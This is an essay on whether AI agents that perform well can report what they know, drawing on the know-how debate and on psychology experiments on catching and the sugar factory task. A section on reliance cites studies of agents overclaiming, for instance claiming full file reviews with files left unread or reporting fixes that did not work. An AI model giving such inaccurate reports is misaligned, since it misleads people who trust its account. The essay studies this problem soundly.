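# Whether strong task performance in AI agents implies knowledge they can report

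## What it would mean for an agent to know its environment

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A program that plays Go is an agent, and so is a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests for a developer. Developers judge agents mostly by task performance, meaning how often and how efficiently an agent reaches its goals. Whether an agent that performs well can also report what it has learned about its surroundings is a separate question, related to the philosophers' distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is so. The question now matters in practice because many agents write an account of their own work, and that account is often the main thing people read.

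### Agents, policies and world models

An agent's environment is everything it acts on. The environment's state is a full description of it at a given moment, and the agent's observations may reveal only part of that state. The agent's policy is the rule, learned or written by hand, that maps its goal and what it has observed to its next action. The environment's transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to the next state s′.

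A world model stands in for the environment's transition function. It can be anything from which one can compute what the environment will do after a given action in a given state. *World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no universally accepted definition and notes that the label now covers video generators that do not represent actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses the term for any learned representation that captures some of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a world model predicts the next state from a state and an action, while an agent selects actions. The narrow sense is more useful for asking what an agent knows, because nearly every trained network has a world model in the broad sense.

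Not all agents can be asked questions. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after it acts, and training adjusts its policy to make high rewards more likely. Training often doesn't build an explicit predictor of the environment. The trained agent outputs only actions, so researchers must look inside it to find out what it has learned.

A language-model agent starts from a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. It produces text both to answer questions and to act, with other software carrying out its commands. Zhu explains why one might hope that the two abilities come together. When an episode is written out as a goal, an observation, an action, the next observation and so on, learning to predict the actions trains a policy, and learning to predict the observations trains a world model. These are different predictions,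 though, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. Zhu adds that ordinary training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions. A language-model agent will nearly always answer when asked, and the fluency of its answer is no evidence of where the answer came from.

### Two agents and an unused button

Picture a hall with two closed doors, one to a study and one to a pantry. In the hall are two buttons, A and B, and a light that is green or red at random. An agent starts each round in the hall, presses one button once, and walks through whichever door opens. It wins if it ends up in the study. The buttons work like this:

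| Light | Button | Door that opens |
|---|---|---|
| green | A | study |
| green | B | pantry |
| red | A | pantry |
| red | B | study |

One agent, the table agent, has a two-line table: on green, press A; on red, press B. The other, the planner, has a world model containing all four lines above. Each round, it runs both buttons through the model and presses the one that leads to the study. Both agents win every round, so their scores are identical.

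Suppose the light was green, both agents pressed A, and each is then asked what B would have done. The planner runs B through its model and predicts that it would have opened the pantry door. The table agent has no entry for B on green. Someone who read its table and trusted that it was a good one could infer that B is no better than A, but not whether B opens the pantry, does nothing or sets off the fire alarm.

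The question is fair only if the table agent had a chance to learn the answer, so suppose that both agents pressed both buttons under both lights during training. The table agent's training used the poor result of pressing B on green to determine which button to write down, and kept nothing else. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that meets this condition. Agents carry out tasks in text-based rooms with keys and locked doors, then take a quiz. A question counts as answerable only if the agent's own route could have revealed the evidence, so an agent that never reached the kitchen isn't expected to know that the apple is there.

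A few lines of code would let the planner print "pantry", so its inability to speak is a minor problem. The table agent cannot speak either, but printing code would not help it.

### Five things "it knows" can mean

People say that an agent knows its environment when it succeeds there, predicts what comes next, answers counterfactual questions, states the rules, or explains its own choices. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different and everything else had stayed the same. A system can have each of these abilities without the next one in the list.

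The table agent succeeds at its task but cannot predict what follows a press, even the right one, because its table has no entry for that. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) found something similar in trained networks. They rewarded agents for visiting every object in a simulated room, then trained a probe, a small model that reads chosen facts off another network's internal activity, to answer questions such as how many blue objects there were. The agent trained on reward alone explored well, but answers read from its internal state were right 31% of the time, against 29% for a system that saw the questions and never the room. An agent with extra training in predicting future images reached 60%, so the questions were not impossible to answer, though a different kind of predictive training reached only 32%. The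 questions were about what the room contained rather than what would happen next, but they show a similar gap between performance and knowledge. The reward did not depend on an object's colour, so nothing in it pushed the network to keep track of colour.

A spectator who watches only the two winning agents can learn to predict what happens without learning any counterfactuals. After a few rounds, the spectator can predict every time that the study door is about to open, but has never seen B pressed on green and has no idea what it does. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a useful world model to predict how the environment changes under intervention as well as which observations go together, so the spectator would not have one. Even a perfect transition function may not be enough to answer a counterfactual question. Suppose the pantry door sticks on half of all days.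 The planner's model then gives pressing B on green a one-half probability of opening the door, but whether B would have opened it this morning depends on whether it was stuck this morning.

The planner can answer any single what-if question about its buttons, but it never outputs a general rule. This hardly matters when the model is four lines long, because one can print them. If the model were a large neural network that predicted the next state from a state and an action, one would have to work out the rules from its predictions. Putting rules into words is also a separate skill from knowing them. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small worlds with hidden rules, each with a designer's note of at most 300 characters. Several notes stated every rule, but a reader model could not reliably reach the goal with them until someone reworded them.

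An agent can state the rules without explaining its choices. Suppose we give the table agent a card with all four lines printed on it and a program that reads from the card. When asked why it pressed A, the agent answers that A opens the study on green. That is a true statement about the hall, but it is a false explanation of the press, because the agent didn't use the card to choose the button. If we rewired the buttons and reprinted the card but left the agent's table unchanged, it would state the new rule and still press the old button.

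These abilities do not each depend on the one before. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), a test of agents on long visual puzzles, a card stating each game's rules raised the share of rules that agents stated correctly from 43% to 88%, but raised level completion only from 50% to 60%. Psychologists and AI researchers call it a dissociation when performance and report diverge, which can happen in either direction. In the quiz experiment by Liu, Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 completed 68.75% of its tasks and answered 50.23% of the questions correctly, while the smaller Qwen3-32B completed 34.38% and answered 58.55% correctly. This comparison is probably not quite fair, because an agent that explores less gets more questions whose correct answer is that it could not have found out, and those may be easier.

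*ICLWorld* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It gave agents tasks that are practically unsolvable without a particular rule, which they had to learn from the material they were given. The agents identified the rule but failed to carry it out in 53–69% of cases, and they succeeded after giving a wrong answer about the rule in at most 6%. When a task can't be solved without the rule, an agent that succeeds will usually be able to state it. The button task is easy to solve without the rule, since two lines out of four are enough.

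### From success to report in four steps

The inference from "it performs well" to "it can tell us what it knows" usually goes unstated. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Success requires information about the environment.
2. The agent holds that information in a form usable for other questions.
3. The information reaches whatever produces the agent's answers.
4. The answers match the information.

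If all four hold, the agent has reportable knowledge, which is what it can state correctly when asked a clear question in a form it can answer.

The first premise is true if read loosely, since the table agent could not win without something linking lights to buttons. But it can fail for a particular fact. If B is rewired to do nothing on green, the table agent still wins every round with the same table. When a policy scores equally well whether or not a fact is true, success with that policy is no evidence that the agent knows the fact. For more demanding tasks, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a policy good enough at many multi-step goals does determine an approximate transition function, and that a policy for immediate goals alone need not.

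A table agent with a second goal shows how premise 2 could fail. In some rounds the agent must reach the pantry, so its table gains one line that pairs green with button B and another that pairs red with button A. The four lines together determine what each button does, and an outsider could reconstruct the wiring from them. But the agent can only look up a goal and a light, and it has no procedure for answering "what does B do?" by searching the table. An experimenter could test this by giving the agent a new task that depends on the same fact, such as keeping the pantry door shut. If the agent has to learn the task from scratch, the information was tied to its old use. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem supports no deeper claim about what an agent knows.

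Premise 3 could fail for a planner fitted with a chat program that sees only a log of winning rounds. The planner's model has the entry for B on green, but the chat program, when asked about B, guesses from what buttons usually do. An experimenter would refute the premise by swapping the two buttons in the planner's model and finding that the presses change but the answers don't. In a language-model agent, one network produces both actions and answers, so there is a route for information that guides the actions to reach the answers. Only experiments can settle whether a given piece of information takes that route.

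An agent's failure to report something does not by itself show that premise 3 or 4 fails. Liu notes that when an agent hands work to a successor and the handover goes badly, either the writer never understood the task or it understood and did not say so, and on real tasks nobody can observe which. Liu's artificial worlds have a known list of rules, so a grader can check each note fact by fact. On a set of mostly difficult worlds, notes by the model GPT-6.1 Sol stated 24% of the facts when the writer had seen only the previous note and one attempt. When the writer could read the record of every earlier attempt, its notes stated 47% in the same 300 characters, which suggests that much of the apparent failure to report came from not yet having worked out the rules.

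Premise 4 fails when the information reaches the point of answering but the answer contradicts it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files small enough to fit in each model's working context. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Of those runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. When an agent did its own reading, the context it used to write the report included a record of the files it had opened. A misleading report in that case seems to be a failure of premise 4, but if the model never consulted the record, premise 3 failed instead.

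### Why it matters to someone who relies on the account

A developer who delegates a task and then reads the agent's report relies on the four-step argument, usually without noticing, by assuming that an agent that does good work probably also gives a good account of it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist in time, but the code discarded every instruction it was meant to run because each began with a comment. The user discovered the problem after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

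Errors like this mix up what the agent did and how its environment works. Of the user complaints sorted in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% involved agents misreporting their own actions, and 3.2% involved agents misreporting the state of the environment. The second figure may be lower only because users catch those errors less often. An unchanged file is easier to notice than a wrong explanation of why the program now works, and Yang and colleagues observe that even successful work can come with a faulty technical explanation.

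How a developer should respond to a bad account depends on which premise failed. The table agent doesn't have the wiring of button B, so rephrasing the question will never produce it, and the only remedy is to test the button. The planner with the badly connected chat program has the information and acts on it, but doesn't state it. Researchers call this latent knowledge, and in this case it makes sense to look for a better way of asking.

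## Knowing how and knowing that

In everyday speech, we would say the table agent knows how to reach the study, although it has no information about what button B does when the light is green. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether human skill is ever like this, or whether a skilled person always knows some truth that guides what they do. Das and colleagues raised the same issue about trained agents when they introduced their question-answering experiment.

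### Ryle's regress

The modern debate starts with the philosopher Ryle's (1945) address *Knowing How and Knowing That*. He attacked the view, which he called intellectualist, that an act is intelligent only because the person first considers some truth or rule and then applies it. Ryle asked what truths a clever chess player knows that a stupid one doesn't. The clever player could pass on every maxim of good play, and the stupid player could memorize and recite them all and still play badly. Even reciting the right maxim at the right moment wouldn't be enough, because seeing that a maxim fits the position and seeing how to apply it both take intelligence.

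Ryle turned this into a regress, which he restated in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Philosophers disagree about its exact form. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* comes to this:

1. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some truth.
3. To use knowledge of a truth, one must consider that truth.
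4. Considering a truth is itself something one does.

Suppose a cook makes an omelette. The first three premises imply that she must consider some truth about omelettes. By the fourth, considering that truth is also something she does, so she must know how to do it, which requires considering a second truth. The same reasoning requires a third, and so on without end, so she could never start cooking. Since cooks do make omelettes, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the second.

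His critics reject other premises. The first premise seems true only of intentional acts, since a clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how but a clumsy person who trips does not. People often consider a truth without intending to, as when a driver sees a red light and brakes, and in those cases the regress stops. The philosopher Carl Ginet attacked the third premise in 1975, arguing that someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, but does not formulate that thought.

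A later version of the regress replaces intentional acts with intelligent ones. Remembering to check the blind spot while reversing a car is intelligent even if the driver never decided to remember it, and applying the right piece of knowledge can be intelligent in the same way. If every intelligent performance needs know-how to guide it, the regress starts again. Intellectualists can reply that such a performance may be evidence of know-how even if know-how didn't guide it. I think Ginet's example is the strongest objection to the regress argument, because it shows that people can act on a truth without first consulting it. Some scholars think Ryle set out to show only this.

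### The intellectualist reply

In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the second premise with an argument from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows an answer to the question of where to find one. "Mary knows how to swim" has the same form, so it should be true if she knows an answer to the question of how she could swim. She knows an answer if she knows that some particular way of swimming is a way for her to swim. One answer is enough, just as a person with a single recipe knows how to make pasta.

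An obvious problem for the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that is that someone can have the relevant knowledge and still not know how to swim. A swimming teacher might point at someone in the pool and say, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil believes it, and so knows that this is a way to swim, but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the pupil has the right truth under the wrong mode of presentation, meaning that the pupil thinks about it in the wrong way. A swimmer thinks of the way of swimming practically, as something to do, while the pupil thinks of it only as something to watch.

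John Koethe objected that a "practical" way of thinking reintroduces know-how into the definition. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, also argues that such ways of thinking cannot solve the problem. Stanley has tried to do without them by requiring the pupil to know a way to swim that is possible in the pupil's current physical state. A counterexample in the encyclopedia, credited there to Glick, describes a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how to swim, watches a recording of herself, and learns that this is how her body can swim today, but would still drown.

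Carlotta Pavese makes the idea of a practical mode more precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the machine can already carry out. Someone who represents a task in this way is able to do it. This answers the objection that the idea is obscure, but it also concedes much to Ryle, because the explanation now relies heavily on basic abilities.

Other critics reject the argument from grammar. French speakers say *Marie sait nager*, literally "Marie knows to swim", and Russian has a verb for know-how that never takes a question after it. Noë concludes in *Against intellectualism* (2005) that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. That seems too strong, since a simple appeal to ability also faces a counterexample, from Katherine Hawley. Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes her smoking does it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke,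 but he can't stand the way she unconsciously taps the cigarette packet. She succeeds whenever she tries, yet it is odd to say she knows how to annoy him. If Joe asked how she did it, she would sincerely give the wrong answer.

### Why neither view guarantees a report

Ryle held that a person shows know-how by doing something well, and that explaining it is a different task. He wrote that giving good advice takes at least three further abilities: to abstract, to express and to impress. He said that experts in fields such as tactics and literary style "cannot tell us what they know". He thought it possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, as Izaak Walton did for fishing and Mrs Beeton for cooking, though someone other than the skilled person may have to do it.

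Intellectualists are no more optimistic, even though they hold that skill involves knowing truths. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) define a skill as a disposition to form the knowledge needed to guide an action, such as the knowledge that one should stop talking now. They add that a tennis player's knowledge of where to move the racket cannot be explained without words like "here" and "this", and that "Not all propositional knowledge is discursive knowledge." In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) likewise holds that a person cannot acquire some ways of thinking about things from description alone. A player may know that *this* is how to return the serve but be able to answer questions about it only by demonstrating the return again.

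So intellectualism supports the four-step argument less than it might seem to. If Stanley and Williamson are right, skilled success involves knowing truths, but the person may still be unable to report those truths or use them to answer other questions. Ryle gives the example of a man who can recite a list of road distances, including Oxford to Henley, but cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford when told how far it is from Henley. Ryle says we would deny that this man still knows the distance from Oxford to Henley.

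### Three meanings of "tacit"

The best-known description of skill that people cannot put into words comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was recognising a face among thousands without being able to say how. The phrase covers three situations without distinguishing them.

Sometimes the knowledge is only unsaid, and a better way of asking would bring it out. Polanyi noted that police can have a witness assemble a face from pictures of noses and mouths, which recovers much of what the witness couldn't describe. In other cases the knowledge is unsayable, meaning that the information guides the performance but the person can't put it into words under any questioning. In still others the information is absent because the skill never required it. An observer who attributes it to the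 performer has then mistaken a description of the performance for something inside the performer.

Testimony from experts can't distinguish between the three possibilities. The American football player Walter Payton, whom Minds Online quotes, said of his moves, "I don't know why I did something. I just did it." Ryle leaned towards the view that the knowledge is absent. He called it a "shuffle" to say that a good chess player who never formulates maxims must know them implicitly.

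Polanyi's example of the cyclist supports Ryle here. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, and the curve brings the bicycle back up. For a lean of angle θ at speed v, the curve that balances the fall has radius r, where

1/r = g tan θ / v²

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, a quarter of the curvature is enough. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride. It is tempting to say that they know it tacitly. But a riderless bicycle, pushed off at the right speed, also steers into its falls and stays up for a while, and nobody thinks that the bicycle knows the formula. Riders must respond to lean and speed somehow, but good riding is no evidence that anything in them represents the square of the speed.

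Chick sexers are a popular but probably bad example of knowledge that people can't put into words. They sort day-old chicks by sex after a glance at the vent, supposedly without being able to say what they see. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar showed novices photographs of chicks, then told them where to look and which shapes to look for. This short instruction raised the novices' accuracy from slightly above chance to roughly that of a group of professionals on the same photographs. The professionals may also use other cues, but at least one good cue can be put into words.

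### What catchers know about catching

Catching a ball is a better test, because psychologists have a well-supported account of how people do it. Imagine a ball coming straight towards a fielder, and let α be the angle of the fielder's gaze above the horizontal. Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the ball starts and ends at eye level, stays in the air for time T and has horizontal speed u. At time t its height above eye level is ½gt(T − t). Its horizontal distance from a person standing where it will come down is u(T − t). Dividing height by distance gives

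tan α = gt / 2u

For a fielder standing where the ball will land, then, tan α rises at a constant rate, while α rises more and more slowly. If the ball is going to drop in front of the fielder, the rise in tan α slows and α eventually falls. If the ball is going overhead, tan α rises faster and faster. A fielder can therefore reach the ball by running forward or back to keep tan α rising at a constant rate, without knowing g, u, T or the landing point.

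Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, report that this account, which covers only balls coming straight at the fielder, explains 99% of the variance in data on how fielders run. They also describe a small artificial network that took the changing angle as input and produced forward or backward acceleration. After about 50 rounds of selection for getting close to the ball, it ran the way people do.

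To find out what catchers could say about this, Reed and colleagues first asked 18 people, all of whom rated themselves above average at ball games, how they would know whether to move for a ball thrown from 20 metres away. Only one, a physics graduate student working it out on the spot, mentioned the angle of gaze, and his theory of how to use it was wrong. The others either credited "experience" or said that they watched for the highest point of the flight. The second answer can't be right, because fielders start running the correct way before the ball reaches that point, and the angle of gaze rises smoothly through it, so the angle doesn't show when the ball is there.

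People may not have thought of the angle, so in a second experiment the researchers explained it to 24 students. The students imagined balls thrown from 8 metres and described how their gaze would move. For a ball caught at eye level, the case that matters for interception, accuracy averaged 28%, and most said their gaze would go up and then down. For other flights, accuracy reached 98%. The students were equally confident throughout. Three judges scored the descriptions, and the reported agreement between them was low (a Kendall's W of 0.21, where 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

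The third experiment made the question as easy as possible by avoiding free description. Nine students caught balls while attending to their gaze, and after each throw picked one of seven descriptions of how it had moved. For the catch nearest eye level, film showed that everyone's gaze had risen at a decreasing rate, but only one person picked that description. Six chose "up and then remaining constant", which is nearly right, since the rise is slow by the end. Two said that their gaze had dropped sharply at the last moment, the opposite of what happened. Average accuracy for eye-level catches, with partial credit, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 in the second experiment (p = .051). Better questioning probably helped, though it is hard to be sure with nine people.

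The students' correct answers may also be misleading. Reed and colleagues suggest that people picture the flight from the side and assume that their gaze goes wherever the ball goes. This assumption gives the right answer for a ball that falls short and the wrong one for a ball caught at eye level, which fits both the pattern of errors and the students' constant confidence. If people do reason this way, a student who correctly described the short throw wasn't reporting the information that controls running, even though the answer matched it.

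A sceptic could say that catchers control some other quantity that they could have reported. Reed and colleagues reply that any such quantity must rise and fall with the angle of gaze, so anyone conscious of it should have been able to work out how the angle changes. This assumes that people can easily convert one into the other, which is plausible for "up or down" but less so for "at a decreasing rate".

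This one skill involves all three meanings of "tacit". People can normally report the direction of their gaze, and better questioning brought out some of what the students had failed to say about it. The catcher seems unable to state the rule connecting gaze to running speed, although a scientist can state it in a line. Reed and colleagues think that the rule lies in the strengths of the catcher's neural connections, in a form that cannot combine with the concepts needed for speech. Knowledge of the landing point is absent, at least from the process that guides the run.

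One of the opening examples in *Skill* is that an outfielder knows where the fly ball will land. On the gaze account, a fielder can catch the ball without knowing where it will land until they both get there. Stanley and Williamson could keep their theory by saying that the fielder knows something else, such as "speed up now", but that knowledge wouldn't let the fielder say where the ball is going. Other skills do involve prediction. Stanley and Williamson point out that advanced cricket batsmen use the bowler's arm movement to help judge the ball's path before its release.

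An experimenter could hide the ball halfway through its flight to test whether a fielder has a prediction they can't report or no prediction at all. A fielder who had already computed the landing point could keep running to it, while one who was only regulating their angle of gaze would lose the information guiding their run. Even a good guess about the landing point wouldn't necessarily show that the fielder had used that prediction to run, since they might have worked it out separately when asked.

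## People who control a system better than they can describe it

Catchers have already practiced for years when they arrive at the laboratory, so an experimenter can't watch their skill and their account of it develop together. Watching both develop requires a system that is new to the participants. The psychologists Berry and Broadbent (1984) used two such systems in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. People got better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them.

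### The sugar factory and the computer person

In one task, the participant manages a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they choose a workforce of 100 to 1,200, see how much sugar the factory made, and try to keep output at 9,000 tons. In the other task, the participant interacts with a "computer person" called Clegg. Both choose from twelve attitudes, ranging from very rude to loving, and the participant tries to make Clegg very friendly and keep it that way. Clegg's reactions are exaggerated. *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning* (Geddes, 1997) gives an example in which Clegg has been polite, the participant is friendly, and Clegg turns loving.

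The same equation runs both tasks. If W is the number of workers in hundreds and P is the output in thousands of tons, then

P(now) = 2W − P(last time) + N

where N is −1, 0 or +1 at random. Any result below 1 or above 12 becomes 1 or 12. Because N makes perfect control impossible, outputs of 8, 9 and 10 all count as on target.

Suppose two managers start from an output of 6 and get the same random shifts. The first repeats whatever worked last time and makes a small change when it stops working. The second always picks the number halfway between the last output and 9, rounding up.

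| Turn | N | First manager's workers | First manager's output | Second manager's workers | Second manager's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | −1 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | +1 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The first manager has behaved sensibly but learned almost nothing. The same 800 workers made 10,000 tons once and 5,000 tons twice. High output on one turn lowers output on the next, which people don't expect of a factory, and the random shifts and the ceiling at 12 make the pattern even harder to see. The second manager's rule works because W = (P + 9)/2 makes 2W − P equal to 9. Rounding makes the rule slightly less accurate, but in the long run it still keeps output on target on five turns out of six.

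A much cruder policy also does fairly well. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, simulated 5,000 managers who employed 900 workers on every turn. They were on target on an average of 10.3 turns out of 30. The human participants in the paper's first experiment averaged 7.6 in their first 30 turns and 9.1 in their next 30. The comparison is rough, because all the humans faced one fixed sequence of random shifts, but it shows that a moderate score is weak evidence of what a manager knows. Five of the 38 participants said afterwards that it was important to employ about 900 workers.

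### Practice and instruction

After the task, Berry and Broadbent gave people a written questionnaire to test what they knew. In a typical question, the factory had a current workforce of 600 and an output of 6,000 tons, and people had to predict its output with a next workforce of 900. Without the random shift, the answer is 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons.

Across three experiments, practice significantly improved participants' control of the systems but had no effect on their answers to questions about them. Verbal instruction alone improved the answers but not control. Control did improve when participants received instruction and also had to think aloud as they worked. Thinking aloud without instruction changed neither score.

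The instructions must therefore have contained something useful for control, but participants seem to have used it only when they had to talk through their choices. Those who worked in silence were a bit like the table agent, which had a card of rules it didn't use.

Dienes (1990), in *Implicit concept formation*, observes that the effect of instruction counts against the idea that the questionnaire was too insensitive to pick up what people had learned. A less sensitive test of the same knowledge should not show a gain that is absent from the control score. If practice had been the only result, an insensitive questionnaire would have been the obvious explanation.

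Participants didn't do well with open questions either. When Berry and Broadbent asked how they had tried to reach the target, many left the answer blank, saying they were "unable to put it into words". Others gave an answer that would fit any player, writing that they had increased and decreased the workforce to change the sugar level.

### Telling someone else how to do it

A participant may leave an answer blank simply because they are tired and not trying very hard. *Insight without Awareness* (W. B. Stanley, Mathews and colleagues, 1989), described in Dienes and Berry's review *Implicit learning* (1997), used a more demanding test. After every ten trials of the factory or computer-person task, each learner gave complete instructions for doing it. The experimenters then asked a novice to follow a transcript of those instructions, and used the novice's score to measure how much the learner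 had managed to put into words.

Some learners improved suddenly, but their instructions didn't help novices until about four blocks, or forty trials, later. The learners were evidently using what they had learned well before they could explain it to others.

One weakness of this test is that novices may not follow good advice. Stanley, Mathews and colleagues gave some participants a rule that would have kept them on target 83% of the time, about as often as the halfway rule would, but they were on target only 60% of the time. In a separate 1989 study of the factory, McGeorge and Burton avoided this problem by turning participants' stated methods into computer programs where possible. After 90 trials, 11 of 28 participants had described a method that scored at least as well as they had, so a large minority could report enough to explain their own success, but most could not. McGeorge and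 Burton did not track when the good descriptions first appeared, so their study can't confirm the forty-trial delay.

The delay has two possible explanations. The learners may have needed time before they could report the information that guided their control of the system. Or they may have watched themselves succeed for forty trials and worked out a description from what they saw, as any spectator could have done. In that case, the accuracy of their instructions would not show that they had gained access to the information that originally guided them.

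### When the two scores rise together

Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the system better tended to give worse answers about it. Of ten correlations between control and questionnaire scores, nine were negative, and the average was −0.31. Some psychologists took this as a sign of two kinds of learning that interfere with each other. The evidence was fairly weak, though, because the correlations ranged from 0.21 to −0.80 and only one was significantly below zero on its own.

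Sanderson (1989), in *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, ran four experiments to find out when better control of a system is associated with better predictions about it. According to Dienes, participants controlled the number of bus passengers and free parking spaces in a transport system by changing the bus schedule and the parking fee. In one group, control improved but predictions did not, as in earlier work, even though Sanderson used a more complete questionnaire. Better control was associated with worse predictions when a graph displayed all the variables, but with better predictions after extended practice without the graph.

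These last two conditions differ in both practice and display, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered. But we would expect a positive correlation after long practice if some people eventually find a rule close to the equation, because they could use it both to control the system and to answer questions about it. The negative correlation would then occur in a middle stage of learning.

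### Success as a narrow education

Buchner and colleagues, including Berry herself, offered a much simpler explanation of the negative correlations. The factory has 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces, giving 144 combinations that each lead to a next output. The questionnaire items are drawn from these combinations. A good controller keeps hitting the target and so sees the same few combinations repeatedly, while a bad controller sees a wider range. The bad controller should therefore be able to answer more of the questions, and this explanation doesn't require two competing kinds of learning.

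Their first experiment gave 38 students two blocks of 30 turns and then 12 questions. In the second block, students who met more combinations spent less time on target (a correlation of −0.40) and gave more right answers (0.37). Students also did better on questions about combinations they had met, answering 56% correctly against 39% of the rest. The theory was meant to explain the correlation between control and answers, but that correlation was only −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

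Buchner and colleagues suspected that the sample mixed people at different stages. A statistical analysis separated out ten students who had mostly done well at both tasks or badly at both. Among the other 28, the correlation between control and answers was −0.73, but this is weak evidence because the analysis used those same two scores to form the groups. The number of combinations each student had met is better evidence because it was not used to form the groups. Among the 28, it correlated at −0.67 with control and 0.64 with answers.

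The second experiment was designed to give some of its 81 students wider experience of the system. About half pursued one target output for three blocks of 20 turns, and the others got a new target in each block. Students with changing targets met more combinations (39.5 on average against 31.1) but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 out of 24 against 9.7). They did worse on combinations they had met than on those they hadn't (27% against 38%).

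Buchner and colleagues suggest that these students saw too many combinations too few times to remember them. The students did learn a simple rule, that the smallest workforce gives the smallest output and the largest gives the largest, and this let them answer some questions about situations they had never seen. The single-target group showed the same pattern as in the first experiment, and the correlation between control and answers (−0.21) was again too weak to distinguish from zero.

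So wide experience helps people answer questions only if they can remember it. Buchner and colleagues say this explanation applies only to the negative correlations, not to other dissociations in control tasks. It does not explain why instruction improved people's answers but not their control of the system. The students who met more combinations in the first experiment also took longer over each turn, so they may have thought harder about the system as well as seen more of it.

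Geddes tested whether narrow experience alone keeps people from learning the rule. In his first experiment, participants told to bring Clegg to a particular attitude learned to do it but couldn't state the rule, as in the original study. Those told to look for the pattern in Clegg's behaviour could state it clearly and predict Clegg's reactions in new situations.

Looking for a pattern also leads people to try more things, so Geddes ran a second experiment in which the participants only watched. They saw a recorded run by someone aiming for a target, which covered a narrow range of situations, but they were told to find the pattern. They still learned the rule. This is strong evidence that narrow experience isn't the only reason people who aim for a target fail to learn it. People can work out a two-term equation from a few examples if they look for one, but players who only want to hit the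 target have no reason to look.

### Storing cases instead of a rule

Broadbent and two colleagues proposed in 1986 that people who control a system well without knowing its equation rely on a look-up table, an internal list of situations and the responses that worked in them. On each new turn, they find the most similar entry and repeat its response. Taatgen and Wallach, in *Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based*, argue that people can learn through rules or stored cases, and that they rely mostly on stored cases in the sugar factory task because its rule is so hard to find.

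A person who works like this should do well on questions about familiar situations and poorly on new ones. Berry had found that people performed at chance when she gave them made-up situations and asked what workforce to choose next, although they had been making this same decision during the task. Marescaux, Luc and Karnas explained this result in 1989 by showing that participants answered better when the target was the one they had trained on and the situation came from their own session. When participants were shown situations they had handled correctly, they gave the same response as before 57% of the time.

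*The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, by Dienes and Fahey, reports a further test with 20 volunteers. The volunteers improved from 8.2 turns on target in the first block of 40 to 13.0 in the second. They then chose a workforce for each of the 12 output levels, shown in isolation, and scored 0.26 on levels they had met in training and 0.07 on new ones. A separate test asked whether they remembered seeing each level. The overlap between the levels they recognised and those they chose correctly for was no greater than chance would predict. Dienes and Fahey take this as a sign that the stored cases guide people without conscious recollection.

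The gap between familiar and new levels is weaker evidence for stored cases than it looks. A manager who always answers "900 workers" will be right when output stands at 8, 9 or 10 and wrong at every other level. Someone aiming for 9 is likely to have met those three levels, so this habit alone would produce a gap without any stored cases. But a fixed habit would lead people to repeat responses that had failed as often as those that had worked. In the pair's earlier experiments, published in 1995, people repeated their old responses more often in situations where those responses had worked than where they had failed.

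Stored cases would also explain why control knowledge is hard to move to a new setting. In 1988 Berry and Broadbent gave people tasks with the same underlying equation but different stories. Practice carried over from one computer person to another and from one transport system to another, but not between the two kinds of task. Telling participants that two similar tasks worked in the same way removed the benefit of practice. When the rule was simpler, and the computer person reacted to the participant's latest move in an obvious way, people could answer questions about the rule, and Dienes and Fahey found that they could also handle new situations.

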